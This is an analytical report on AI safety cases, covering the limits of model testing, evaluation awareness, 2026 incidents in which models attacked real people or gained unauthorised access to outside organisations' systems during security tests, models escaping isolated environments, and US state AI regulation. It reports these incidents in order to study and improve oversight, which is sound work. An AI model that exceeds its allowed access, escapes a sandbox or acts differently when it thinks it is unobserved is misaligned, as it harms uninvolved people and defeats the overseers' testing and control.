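The critics seem right that a case written at the end comes too late to change much. But their comparison with engines is limited, because engineers know fairly well how a thicker blade changes an engine's strength, while developers know much less about how a training decision changes a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine, and a whole-life case would still depend largely on tests. Anthropic's 2026 report partly addresses the criticism, since it covers use inside the company and treats the training process as evidence. A fuller response would show which training decisions the company changed because of a hazard.

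### What the tests measured

All three types of argument rely on tests, and findings from 2026 weaken each of the usual ways of reading the results.

The first problem is that an average score hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. They could solve every group of related questions at least once, so they lacked consistency rather than ability.

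The 86% isn't an estimate of reliability in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But an agent often has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only 54% of the time.

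A single-try score is misleading in an inability argument because it can understate what a model can do. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 tries on average has a 95% chance of failing any single try. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to rule out that success rate at 95% confidence, and even then only if the model was really trying.

Models also often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The suspicion was correct and is harmless in itself, but it matters if the model would have acted differently without it.

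Suppose a model misbehaves only in runs where it doesn't consider whether it is being tested. Only about 40 of 1,000 clean test runs would then be informative. They would rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 7% in such runs, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 had counted.

Correcting for a model's suspicion that it is being tested requires knowing how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites another measure, taken from Anthropic's own audit. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a real choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this improved or worsened the model's behaviour.

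In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, a model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real.

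### The tests that were connected to the internet

AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In a separate set of security tests on Claude models, Anthropic believed the models had no internet access, and the models were told they were in a simulation without it. However, a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

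Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

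The wider scan found the four known incidents again, which is modestly reassuring. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Claude might also overlook things in a transcript that another copy of Claude overlooked during the test.

A safety case for the tests should have stated that the test environment was isolated and given evidence for it. Someone could have gathered that evidence by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each test. As with the Nimrod's fire suppression system, a reviewer who checked only the logic would have had no reason to question the claim. Isolation can also fail when the setup is correct, because a capable model may find a way out. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

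These incidents support Feakins and colleagues' main complaint. The outsiders were exposed to harm during testing, so a case that covered only whether a model was safe to release would not have included them.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate the largest developers. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main duties:

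| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois (SB 315) | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

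A framework states how a developer will assess and manage serious risks. Publishing it lets outsiders compare the developer's promises with its actions, but doesn't show that keeping the promises would make a model safe. Incident reports can reveal what the framework missed, though only after someone notices the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer kept its commitments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will test every new model for hacking skills in an isolated environment, and that a senior manager will approve the results. An auditor can confirm that the tests took place, the scores were below the limit and the manager signed. The developer could pass even if each model had only one try at each task, recognised the test and was connected to the internet.

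To judge whether the argument is sound, the auditor would have to ask how often a dangerous model would get the same scores and whether the limit is related to the harm. That takes different expertise, and two competent auditors could disagree without a settled standard of proof.

Some outside reviews already come closer to this. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw an unredacted version and other material, and assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. But these reviews depend on what the developer agrees to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't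 change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.
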